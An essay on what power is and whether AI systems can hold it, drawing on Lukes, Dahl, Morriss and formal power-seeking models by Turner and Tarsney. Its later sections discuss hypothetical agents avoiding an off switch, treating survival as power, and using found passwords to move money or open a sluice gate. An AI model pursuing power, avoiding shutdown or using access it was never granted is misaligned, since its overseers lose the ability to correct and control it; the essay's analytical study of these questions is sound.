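# What Kind of Thing Power Is, and Whether an AI System Can Hold It

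## What is being asked when an AI system is called powerful

In social and political theory, power is roughly the ability to make things happen, especially to affect what other people do. It is among the most disputed concepts in those fields. In daily life, by contrast, people have little difficulty telling who has power and who does not, as Menge (2020) remarks in *Fictional Expectations and the Ontology of Power*. For most of its history, the debate concerned rulers, classes, employers and states. It now includes software, because computer systems rank job applicants, choose what people read and assign them work. Some writers ask whether such systems hold power themselves or only serve those who do.

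The sentence "this system has power over its users" has at least five meanings. Suppose the system is a navigation app that most drivers in a city follow. The sentence may describe an ability, since the app could send half the city down one street, whether or not it ever does. It may describe a relationship in which drivers rely on the app for their route but the app does not depend on any particular driver. It may describe a past event, such as the app emptying the motorway that morning. It may describe a social arrangement in which delivery firms time their drivers against the app's route, the council has stopped maintaining the road signs, and drivers who ignore the app are worse off. Or it may describe an official position, which the app would have if the police had put it in charge of evacuation routes.

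An app might hold the official position while every driver ignores it, or have the ability for years and never use it. So two people can agree on everything the app does and still disagree about whether it has power.

### Power to and power over

Engineers and journalists also call an AI model powerful when it does hard tasks well, which is a different sense of the word. *Power to* is the ability to bring about an outcome, whether or not it involves other people. Someone who can swim has the power to cross a river. *Power over* is one party's ability to affect what another does, has, believes or wants. A common example is a boss who can fire an employee. Menge uses this example to show how much such power depends on third parties. The boss can't fire someone through her own skill or strength, because the personnel department has to stop the salary, the guard has to refuse entry and the IT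 staff have to close the account.

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) classifies power over others by how it is exercised. Suppose Alice wants trade secrets from Bob, who works for a rival firm. She can harm him directly by breaking his arm. She can threaten to have it broken, which removes his option of keeping quiet unharmed. Or she can change what he believes and wants by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. Lazar counts this last method as an exercise of power even though it involves no threat and perhaps no harm. It probably matters most for systems whose output is text and rankings.

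Theorists disagree about whether power to or power over is the more basic notion. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, treats power over as one kind of power to. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, agrees, arguing that power over someone would not be power if it were not the power to do or prevent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the word has two fundamentally different meanings that no account should try to merge. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, favors power to, and adds that people often get their way through the help of others, with no resistance to overcome. English uses one word for both notions, but Latin has two, which Lukes borrows from Spinoza. *Potentia* is the power of things in nature, including people, to exist and act, and *potestas* is the word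 for being in someone else's power.

Using the same word for *power to* and *power over* causes problems in discussions of AI. A model that translates a contract or finds a bug has *power to*, but this doesn't show that it has *power over* anyone. Sometimes the user is the one who gains *power to*, as in Lazar's example of an image generator that lets a person with limited artistic skill make a pleasing picture. The argument about whether AI systems hold power is mostly about *power over*.

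In a still wider sense of the word, a magnet has the power to move iron. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, calls the power of any thing, living or not, to cause changes "entity power". He distinguishes it from "agent power", the capacity of an agent that acts on intentions to obtain what it might want. Software clearly has entity power, since a server running it can heat a room.

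### Holder, exercise and vehicle

We need three more terms to keep the argument from going in circles. The holder is whatever has the power, as distinct from what the power is used on or with. When a bailiff evicts a tenant on a court's order, the holder might be the bailiff or the court. An exercise is an occasion when power is used, as when a teacher fails a student. The vehicle is what gives a holder its power, such as a weightlifter's muscles or a rich family's money. For an AI system, the vehicle would include computing hardware.

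Lukes takes the distinction between a power, its exercise and its vehicle from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who used it to explain two old mistakes. Hume thought the difference between a power and its exercise "wholly frivolous", and so reduced powers to their exercise. Descartes reduced powers to their vehicles when he tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Lukes finds both mistakes in social science. Some researchers count who wins in open decisions and call the winners powerful. Others count soldiers, weapons or wealth, although the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and still did not get its way. Someone writing about AI could make the same mistakes by treating the number of decisions a system has made, or the number of chips it runs on, as its power. On Lukes's view, these counts are evidence of power but not power itself.

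That verdict is not neutral, however, because anyone who says that power is something over and above its exercise and its vehicle is already saying that it is a capacity. A theorist who thinks power exists only while somebody is using it can still use the word "exercise", but will deny that power is anything more than its exercise.

### A question about what power is

Philosophers call a question ontological when it asks what kind of thing something is, or whether it is a thing at all. Little (2013), in *The ontology of power*, asks whether power exists or whether the word is a cover for a range of other social things and relations. Parietti complains that political scientists have mostly answered two different questions, how power works and who has it, and believed they had answered the ontological one. On a standard definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something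 B would not otherwise do. Parietti points out that "can" just means "has the power to", so the definition uses the notion it was supposed to explain. At best, it gives conditions for detecting power without explaining what power is.

The ontological question is also separate from whether a given power is legitimate. Abizadeh insists that having power is not inherently wrong, and that people may even welcome power over them. Lazar holds that power over people must serve justified ends, be exercised through proper procedures, and be held by those entitled to hold it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple built a contact-tracing protocol for their phones that kept data decentralised, and health authorities could not use it to augment manual tracing. Lazar objects that two companies had no authority to decide, for everyone, how to weigh privacy against public health. This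 objection makes sense only if the companies did have the power to decide, so the question of legitimacy comes second. Domination is likewise a narrower notion than power, because it is subjection to power that nobody constrains or holds to account.

The separation does not quite break down even if power consists in rights and permissions that people accept, because people may accept a right they ought to reject.

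The sociologist Bruno Latour, whom Lukes quotes, called power a "pliable and empty term" and proposed to abandon it. He argued that "power" names the thing that needs explaining, which is that other people obey. Lukes compares the worry to Molière's doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive power". Saying that staff follow a computer's instructions because it has power over them is equally empty without a further reason, such as their need for wages to pay rent. Parietti accepts this objection for any science concerned only with causal explanations, but holds that we could not say what politics is without the concept. Lukes gives a more practical reply, that people need to know what others could do to them or for them in circumstances that have not yet arisen, and talk of power sums up that knowledge. This seems enough to keep the word, since a worker deciding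 whether to refuse a shift wants to know beforehand what would happen.

### Who has power over the night shift?

Suppose a warehouse uses an automated manager that assigns night shifts and can cut workers' hours. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 workers assigned a night shift, 90 work it, while 20 of 100 workers not assigned one work a night anyway because they have swapped with a colleague or want the money. The two groups are otherwise alike. A human supervisor overrides 5 in 100 assignments. A vendor built the system, the employer sets its targets, and a labour authority can suspend it.

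The attendance figures follow a pattern from Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right, which they all do. Nobody would call that power, since they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does have power over the drivers. In Dahl's numerical example, a student called Jones has about 1 chance in 100 of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100. The professor's power over Jones, in this one respect, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98.

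By the same subtraction, the assignment in the warehouse makes a difference of

0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

The 20 in 100 who work nights without being asked are like the drivers who would have kept right anyway. The 10 who stay home show that an assignment doesn't get everyone to work.

So an assignment greatly affects what these workers do, but the 0.70 figure doesn't show who or what holds that power. It measures the effect of being on the list, and it might well have been the same if a clerk had drawn up the same rota by hand, backed by the same loss of hours.

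Several parties could be said to hold the power here. The system picks the names. The supervisor can strike a name off, and she did so five times in a hundred, though she may have been able to do it far more often. The vendor wrote the software but may never have heard of the warehouse. The employer sets the system's goal but doesn't decide who works on Tuesday. The labour authority could stop the whole practice but has no say in any single shift. Or perhaps no single party holds the power, and the whole arrangement constrains the workers, including their need for the hours.

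Many people will feel that the system has no power of its own and only passes on power that the employer or somebody else holds. This transmission view gets some support from an argument Lukes made about human beings. In a 2005 lecture published by the American Social Science Research Council, he argued that people have power only when they are able to act otherwise, and that those whose circumstances leave them no alternative merely transmit what social structures dictate. He added that deciding when this is so takes judgment and is highly contentious. Lazar, by contrast, thinks a computing system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise and is not under someone else's effective control.

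Whether the transmission view is right depends in part on what it is that the system would be transmitting. Philosophers and social theorists have given five main answers:

- Power is a capacity, which its holder may have without ever using it, or in Lukes's words "a potentiality, not an actuality".
- Power is a relation between parties, so that, as Little concludes, it is no "thing" in its own right but a characteristic of how someone stands to other people and institutions.
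- Power exists only in its exercise, a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in Iris Marion Young, who followed Michel Foucault, and on which an unused power is no power.
- Power is a feature of social structures and of the positions within them, such as that of shift manager, and whoever or whatever fills the position comes into it.
- Power is a status that other people confer, as they do on the police, whose authority, Lukes observed in the SSRC lecture, could begin to lose its meaning in the chaos of the New Orleans Superdome after Hurricane Katrina.

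## Power as a capacity that can exist unused

Suppose the warehouse's automated manager has never cut anyone's hours. Most people would still say that it can, and that workers who come in at night because it could cut their hours are responding to something real. The capacity view takes this "can" literally and defines power as what a holder could bring about, so a holder who does nothing all year may have as much power as one who acts every day.

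### Two fallacies

In *The Origin of the Soul*, Kenny uses whisky to illustrate the difference between a power, its exercise and its vehicle. Whisky has the power to intoxicate even while it is in the bottle. The vehicle of that power is the alcohol, which can be weighed, unlike the power itself. A vehicle can also be a property rather than an ingredient, as with the size and shape that give Kenny's wedding ring the power to fit on his finger.

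Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) is the most systematic defence of the capacity view. Morriss calls the two mistakes that Lukes found in social science the *exercise fallacy*, which equates power with its use, and the *vehicle fallacy*, which equates power with what it rests on. Parietti connects the exercise fallacy with a complaint that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made against Dahl in 1962, that under his definition power exists only where someone visibly exercises it. The complaint hardly applies to Dahl's wording, which is about what A *can* get B to do. It is a fairer criticism of the practice of counting who won which vote, because a powerful group may keep an issue off the agenda without doing anything.

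People keep their abilities between uses. *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (Kenny, 2013) points out that someone can know a hymn for years without singing it. A better argument against the exercise fallacy comes from blame. Suppose a lifeguard sits and watches a swimmer drown. People blame him because he could have saved her. If power existed only while somebody was using it, he would have had no power to save her, and so he would have an excuse. *What is Power?* (Fair Start Movement, 2023), a survey of theories of power, summarises Morriss's general point that we excuse people by showing that they could not have brought about an outcome, and accuse them of omission by showing that they could have and chose not to.

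Kenny illustrates the vehicle fallacy with a car's ability to slow down, which depends on its brake mechanism. A brake mechanism in a box on a garage shelf slows nothing down, so anyone who thought the mechanism and the ability were the same would have to say that the box contains the ability to slow a car. Kenny thinks that people who identify the mind with the brain go wrong in the same way. One can weigh a brain, like the alcohol in whisky, but not a mind, which on his view is a capacity.

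The opposite mistake is to treat a power as a thing in its own right. In a fairy tale that Kenny cites, a witch takes an old wife's gift of the gab and gives it to a water-butt. Kenny finds this absurd because the same power cannot pass from one possessor to another. If he is right, the claim that software "only passes on" its owner's power cannot be literally true. Either the software has a power of its own, even if that power depends on the owner at every moment, or it has none and the owner uses the software to act.

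*Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour* (2010) holds that abilities are distinguished by who or what has them and by what counts as exercising them. So when a company copies an AI model to a customer's server, any similar power the second system gains is a separate power, not the original one transferred. Whether it gains one depends on what the customer connects it to.

On this account, a thing can have powers without having a mind. Kenny argues in the same lecture that computers do not have minds because people give their symbols meaning, yet he grants powers to whisky and rings. An AI system therefore has powers on his account, if only what Abizadeh calls entity power. It is harder to say which powers it has, and under what conditions.

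### Bringing something about

Some effects on people are not exercises of power. Morriss separates *affecting* something, which is altering it in any way, from *effecting* something, which is bringing it about. Fair Start Movement lists the cases he collected from other writers. The victim who carelessly displays a full wallet affects the thief who robs him. A driver who overturns a car affects the insurance company that has to pay. A financier who goes bankrupt ruins thousands of savers. None of them exercises power in doing so. By the same reasoning, a booking system that crashes and strands ten thousand passengers affects them, but the crash is no evidence that it has power over them.

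Morriss also thinks that someone can have power without making any difference. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which you own a machine that brings rain within six hours when you press a button. Suppose it was going to rain today anyway. A gardener would say you still have the power to make rain, since she cares that the plants get water and the machine lets you make sure they do. Someone who wanted to know what caused the flood in the valley might well say you don't.

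The same distinction applies to the warehouse figures. Dahl's subtraction gave the assignment a score of 0.70, which measures the difference the assignment made. But an employer who only wants the shift staffed has no reason to subtract the workers who would have come anyway. She wants to know how often a worker on the list turns up, which is 90 times in 100. Both figures are correct, but the 0.90 is closer to what Morriss means by power. It still falls short of the 1.00 that a system would need to *ensure* attendance.

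### Ability and ableness

Morriss distinguishes *ability*, which is what someone could do given suitable conditions, from *ableness*, which is what someone can do as things stand. A surgeon on a desert island without instruments still knows how to remove an appendix, but she cannot operate if a fellow castaway falls ill. Morriss would say that she has the ability but lacks the ableness. His own example of a man who is not able to do something is Abel, who cannot get out of a locked room. Abel can still walk as well as ever, but he cannot leave, and Morriss remarks that it makes no difference to him whether someone locked him in on purpose or the wind blew the door shut.

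Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes abilities as stable features that people can rely on in many situations, unlike opportunities, which depend on circumstances. Ableness requires both an ability and an opportunity, so it is more fragile than an ability, and people often have to compete for it. One traveller's ability to sit in a seat does not interfere with another's, but when one seat is left on the last train, each is able to take it only if the other does not.

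English uses "power" for both ability and ableness. A retired general may still have the ability to command an army but lack the ableness, because he no longer has an army. Someone who says he has lost his power means ableness, while someone who fears a coup may be thinking of his ability. For people who have to live with a powerful party, ableness usually matters more, since it determines what that party can do to them tomorrow. From the party's ability, they can judge what to expect if circumstances change. Menge, however, doubts that power is one stable capacity.

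The distinction matters for AI systems because a model's circumstances can change so much while the model stays the same. Suppose a company trains a language model and stores its weights, the numbers produced by training, on a disk in a locked cabinet. It also runs the same weights on a server as a chat program with no tools, which can write replies but cannot search, send or buy anything. Finally, it runs them as an agent that orders spare parts for a factory, with an email account, logins at forty suppliers and a spending limit of £50,000.

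Someone who commits the vehicle fallacy will say that all three have the same power because their weights are identical. Someone who commits the exercise fallacy will say that the ordering agent has no power at three in the morning, when it has nothing to order. Both conclusions are wrong.

The file in the cabinet is not able to do anything, but whether it has abilities is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action, and a file on a disk is a poor candidate for an agent. In some ways the file resembles a coma patient in a case that Vetter takes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. The patient would move an arm if he tried, but he is unable to try. The file would produce fluent answers if somebody loaded it onto suitable hardware and gave it a prompt, but it cannot start any of this itself. Kenny distinguishes a capacity from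 a capacity to acquire capacities. An adult who knows English has the capacity to speak it, while a baby who could learn English has only the capacity to acquire that capacity. In this sense, the file is perhaps one step further back than a running program.

The chat program has the ability to order spare parts, in that it could fill in the order correctly if somebody gave it a login, but it cannot order them without one. It can still influence the people who read its replies. If changing what people believe is a way of exercising power, as Lazar holds, a program with no tools may have a good deal of power over a reader who trusts it.

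The ordering agent can spend £50,000 even on days when it spends nothing. It has no more skill than the chat program, but the company has given it opportunities, which could disappear in an afternoon.

### The key and the changed lock

A *disposition* is a property that consists in what its bearer would do under certain conditions. Fragile things, for example, are disposed to break when struck. Philosophers have often assumed that dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning that they depend only on what the thing itself is like, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. Jennifer McKitrick argued against this in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). A key has the power to open a certain front door, but it loses that power if the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. The power is *extrinsic* because it depends partly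 on something outside its bearer.

The key still has the power to open locks of a certain shape, and one might say that this is the only power it ever had. But the power to open a particular door is a different one, and it is the one that matters to a burglar who has copied the key. The words people use tend to hide this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conventional terms for dispositions, such as "fragile", which don't explicitly mention conditions, from canonical ones, which spell them out. "Powerful" also leaves the conditions unstated. Saying that an agent is disposed to pay an invoice when it receives one, so long as the bank accepts its credentials, is clumsier but shows clearly what would end the power.

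If the factory now revokes the ordering agent's payment credentials, the agent loses the power to pay suppliers, just as McKitrick's key has lost the power to open the door, even though nobody has changed the agent's weights or code. The agent keeps the ability to fill in a payment order. It may also keep the power to get a supplier paid, if it can still email a colleague in accounts who does whatever it asks.

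A power can be an agent's own even when it is extrinsic, meaning that it depends on things outside the agent. A key that fits a lock can open the door, even though the householder could change the lock at any time. People's powers are often extrinsic in the same way. A boss can fire someone only while the personnel department cooperates, and a surgeon whose instruments are lost at sea is no longer able to operate.

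Removing a power is also different from blocking its use. Vetter describes how a glass stays fragile in bubble wrap. The wrap *masks* the disposition, which means it stops the glass from breaking without making it less fragile. A supervisor who rejects every payment the agent submits, but leaves its credentials in place, is more like the bubble wrap than like someone who revokes the credentials. The suppliers go unpaid in both cases. But if the supervisor falls asleep, the payments go through, whereas an agent without credentials has to wait until someone issues new ones.

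Philosophers call a trickier case *finkish*. Vetter's example is a dead wire that would become live as soon as a conductor touched it. The wire is not disposed to conduct electricity now, but anyone who tests it by touching it will get a shock. An AI agent would be in the same position if it had no permission to make payments but the firm's help desk automatically granted every request for permission. A security team that listed only the agent's current permissions would miss this, so it ought to list what the agent could obtain by asking.

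### Whether resources can measure power

If permissions matter this much, a list of an agent's resources may be a better guide to its power than Morriss allows. In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), the political scientist Keith Dowding accepts the distinction between ability and ableness, but argues that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if we measure resources relative to other people's. The power of money, for example, depends on how much everyone else has.

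Suppose an AI agent with £1,000 is bidding against two rivals for the last free block of time on a computing cluster. If each rival has £400, the agent can get the block whatever they do, since together they have only £800. If each has £2,000, it can't get the block unless they both let it. If each has £600, it can outbid either of them but not both together, so what it can do depends on whether they pool their money. The agent has the same £1,000 in all three auctions, but what it can do with it differs. The third auction shows why Dowding concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power.

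Position can also be a resource. Dowding cites studies of US state supreme courts which found that when judges vote in order of seniority, the decision goes with the first voters more often than when the judges vote in reverse or random order. Each judge has one vote, so the advantage of voting first would not show up in a count of votes.

Dowding seems right about how to measure power, but this undermines Morriss less than it seems to. Once the description of the agent's £1,000 includes everyone else's money and their willingness to combine, it describes what the agent is able to do in that auction rather than a vehicle in Kenny's sense. Anyone who counts only the £1,000 still commits the fallacy. Likewise, the number of chips a company owns is a poor measure of its power, and its share of all the chips that anyone can use is a better one.

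Researchers on AI risk often define power in a way that raises the same worry. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals in their environment. Money, computing hardware and influential friends all fit this definition, and all of them are vehicles. But money is useless where nothing is for sale, so by including the environment, the definition partly does what Dowding asks.

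The problem with Carlsmith's definition is the phrase "many kinds of agents". Suppose the bank that holds the ordering agent's money requires a video call with a human being before every transfer. The money would help most agents with most goals, so by this definition the agent has acquired power, yet it can't spend any of the money. Now suppose instead that the agent has found the password to a single sluice gate. The password is useless for nearly every goal, but it gives the agent the power to flood a village. As an account of what power is, then, the definition does commit the vehicle fallacy, since it picks out the things that usually give people power and not what a particular holder can do with them.

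It suits Carlsmith's purpose better, because he wants to predict what an AI system with unintended goals would try to get, and that requires knowing what is useful whatever the goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". How much follows from that remark depends on how power is defined, and several researchers have tried to define it mathematically.

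### The POWER measure

The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* in 2021. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. Every state carries a reward. The score of a state, which they wrote in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

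POWER(s) = average over R of [ ((1 − γ) / γ) × (V(s) − R(s)) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. Since nobody knows the agent's goals, the researcher draws R at random from some chosen distribution and averages over the draws.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much.
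- V(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could expect from s onwards, if it acted perfectly in the light of R.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent receives it whatever it does next.
- (1 − γ) / γ is a scaling factor that turns a total over an endless future into an average per step.

The formula is simpler to use than to read. Suppose that from s the agent can move to any of k end states, and that it stays for ever in the one it picks. Let the rewards of the end states be independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. A perfect agent goes to the end state with the largest reward, M. From then on it collects M at every step, which is worth

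γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM / (1 − γ).

The scaling factor cancels everything except M. POWER(s) is therefore the average value of the largest of k random numbers. The chance that all k of them fall below some value x is x^k, so the average of the largest is the area under the curve 1 − x^k between 0 and 1:

1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

The score is 1/2 with one reachable end state, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. Each additional end state adds less than the one before, and the tenth raises the score by less than 0.01.

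The model also yields a prediction about an agent at a fork where one branch leads to a single end state, such as being switched off, and the other leads to three. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chance that the agent will avoid the off switch is 3 in 4. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep a wide range of options open.

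This is the capacity view in mathematical form. A state's score depends on what an agent in it could achieve, so an agent that never moves has as much POWER as one in the same state that is about to move. The score tracks ableness more than ability, because the model includes what each action would do in that environment, including when a door is locked. The score is also extrinsic. If the agent's owner revokes a permission it needs to reach two of its three end states, its score falls from 3/4 to 1/2 even though its weights have not changed.

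But the scale is odd, because an agent with a single possible future, which can influence nothing, still scores 1/2. The formula measures how well an agent could expect to do, and an agent with no choices may still do well by luck. Only the difference between scores is related to power in the ordinary sense.

### Tarsney's four definitions

Tarsney objects that theorems of this kind rest on rather specific assumptions about an agent's goals, above all that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. He works instead with decision trees, which map an agent's choices and the chance events that may follow them. A plan for getting through the tree gives each final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power, on his account, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

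- *Inclusion.* Situation A gives more power than situation B if every lottery available in B is available in A, and A offers others as well. A restaurant that adds a dish to its menu gives its customers more power in this sense.
- *Interiority.* Every lottery available in B lies strictly inside the range available in A, so that A extends the agent's reach in every direction. Extra money might do this for someone who can buy a better chance of anything.
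- *Permuted inclusion.* A includes B once one has swapped the labels of some outcomes. A choice between tea and coffee then gives more power than water alone, even though water is not on offer.
- *Permuted interiority.* The range in A extends beyond the range in B in every direction, again after some swapping of labels.

Tarsney then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility but has random goals. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it could have any set of preferences except indifference to everything. If one option gives the agent more power in the sense of interiority, it is virtually certain to choose that option. If the option gives more power in the sense of inclusion or permuted interiority, the agent is more likely than not to prefer it.

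Permuted inclusion is weaker. Suppose one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second option lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option confers more power by this definition, because it contains the first option with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus another lottery. But an agent who prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the first option, and an agent with the opposite preference will take the second. Since the two preferences are equally likely, the extra lottery doesn't make the second option more likely to be chosen.

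The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful tautological and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks they still have consequences. An agent that gains from a more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. The results also apply to survival, because destruction leaves an agent with only one lottery, which it could usually have had by staying alive and doing nothing. Survival therefore gives it at least as much power, and nearly always more.

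More surprisingly, we cannot rank every pair of situations by power in a way that also predicts which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves this for any number of outcomes from three upwards. In an example with four, option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, gets an expected value of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. The first agent therefore prefers A, which gives it the power to avoid the worst outcome, while the second prefers B, which gives it the power to promote the best.

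One can still put the options on a single scale by choosing a distribution of goals, as Turner and colleagues do. If the four outcomes have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, A and B both average exactly 0.6. The tie depends on the chosen distribution, and it hides the fact that hardly any individual agent would be indifferent between the two. So even if power is a capacity, there may be no answer to which of two AI systems has more of it until someone specifies what the power is for.

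Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that agents with most goals will pursue power, but that it may predict little. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and his definitions of power may all fail to rank such options. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power or something close to it, which almost any goal would make tempting. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In a world where many parties hold one another in check, pursuing power is risky, and an agent may have to give up other things it wants. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems have random goals, and says they might have values that make them averse to seeking power.

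### What the numbers leave out

In both models, the researcher supplies the list of actions available to an agent, and the mathematics works out what follows from it. This fits Parietti's charge of circularity, which he extends to capacity theorists because, in his view, they only replace the word "power" with "capacity", "ability" or "ableness". He prefers to say that power is possibility, as opposed to necessity. His objection is fair if the aim is to define power in more basic terms, but it matters less for comparing two positions, because people can often agree on which actions are open to an agent without being able to define "open".

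The score also leaves out authority. Suppose two AI agents can each move money out of the same account, one because the owner has authorised it and the other because it has found the password. If both can reach the same end states, they have the same score. A modeller could lower the second agent's score by adding the risk that the bank will notice the theft and close the account. But that captures only what happens to an agent without authority, not what it is to have authority.

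The scores don't depend on whether the agent has any goals of its own. POWER is an average over goals that the researcher supplies, so it is the same for an agent with strong ambitions, an agent with none, and a counter that someone moves around a board by rolling dice. Tarsney excludes systems that are indifferent between all outcomes, on the ground that they hardly count as agents, but this is an assumption of his model, not a test of whether a given system prefers some outcomes to others. A high score therefore cannot show that an AI system has what Abizadeh calls agent power.

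The largest omission from these models is other people, who appear only as part of the surroundings, with reactions that the modeller has fixed in advance. This can lead to a strange result. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them proposed something else, the others would agree. Each of them is certain to get any pizza they propose, so they all have absolute power at once. Tarsney accepts this, and adds that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way.

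Lukes made a similar complaint about theories that start from what someone can do. In a passage that Fair Start Movement quotes, he objected that the conflict in power "disappears altogether from view", along with the main reason for studying power, which is to find out how some people secure the compliance of others. Pansardi raises a related challenge by stressing how much people depend on one another. Morriss replies in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that this is an important fact about the world but doesn't change the concept of power, which is still a concept of ability. He may well be right, but the three bidders at the auction could not have worked out what any of them was able to do without asking what the other two would do in response.

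## Power as a relation between parties

On the relational view, power exists only between parties, so a description of one party alone omits it. A castaway alone on an island may be able to swim, fish and build a hut, but she has power over nobody. If a second castaway comes ashore and the first has the only fishing line, the first gains power over the newcomer without learning or acquiring anything.

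### Weber, Dahl and the first place in the relation

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able "to carry out his own will despite resistance". *Power and Integrated Health Care* gives the full wording, which adds that it doesn't matter what this probability rests on. A landlord with a lease and a burglar with a gun may therefore have equal power over the person in the flat. But the definition requires the stronger party to have a will, so a system without one could not have power in Weber's sense, however many people followed its instructions.

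Dahl kept the probability and dropped the will. The subtraction that gave the warehouse system 0.70 is his measure, M, of A's power over B:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

In the warehouse example, x stands for working the night shift and w for putting the worker's name on the list. The highest score is 1, when A always gets B to do something B would never do otherwise, and a score of 0 means A has no power over B. Dahl also allows negative scores, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy, who would have stayed home, goes swimming. Suppose 90 in 100 teenagers avoid a crash diet without being warned, but only 85 in 100 do after a health chatbot warns them against it. The chatbot's score is −0.05. Dahl admits that people don't usually call this power, but he notes that the measure does not depend on what A intends.

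So the formula allows a machine to be A, but Dahl chose to exclude machines. His actors are individuals, groups, roles, offices, governments and other "human aggregates". He set aside relations between people and inanimate objects because human relations would give him enough to do. He also distinguished an actor from the *base* of its power, which is the resources it can exploit, and the *means*, which is how it exploits them. When he threatens to fail a student, his right to fail the student is the base and the threat is the means. In these terms, the transmission view is that the automated manager is one of the employer's means.

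The number 0.70 cannot confirm this, because any party can go in A's place as long as it does something that might change what workers do. Take the employer. Say the system lists 60 in 100 workers when she orders a large night shift and 10 in 100 when she orders a small one. A worker's chance of working that night is

- large shift: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62
- small shift: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27

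The employer's M is 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35, half the system's, although she could switch the system off at short notice. The labour authority may score even lower. If it suspends the system and a clerk takes over the rota, attendance may not change, in which case the authority would score 0. The vendor's score would depend on which of its decisions one tested.

Dahl would not have ranked these parties by their scores, because he thought two actors' scores can be compared only if the actors, their means, the people they affect and the responses they get are comparable. He left that to the researcher's judgment. For example, he could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit, but he saw no way to say whether he or the police had more power. The employer and her software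 are at least as hard to compare, since she can also change wages or close the warehouse.

Dahl's requirement that A must act before B responds gives better evidence about who belongs in the position of A. A company president who announces policies that the top officials always carry out seems to run the company, until an investigator learns that the head of sales proposed every one of those policies beforehand. The employer resembles that president if her staffing order always matches the figure that the system recommended the day before. But somebody at the vendor wrote the forecasting rule before that, and the employer chose the vendor earlier still. The order of events can expose someone who only announces other people's decisions, but it doesn't determine how far back to look.

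It can also mislead by making someone who only predicts an outcome look influential. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, they had no record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the vote itself. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would therefore look influential without having changed anything. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. Software that predicts behavior could easily look influential in the same way. If a rota program listed only people who were going to come in anyway, everyone on the list would come in, but the program would have had no power over them. The warehouse figures avoid this problem only because the listed and unlisted workers are otherwise alike.

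### Power as the other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, criticized researchers for treating power as an attribute of a person or group. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and be subservient to another, so saying that X has power tells us nothing unless we specify over whom. The same criticism applies to some writing about AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes certain advanced AI systems as de facto "centers of power" and no longer just instruments of existing institutions. By Emerson's argument, such a claim needs to specify who depends on these systems and for what.

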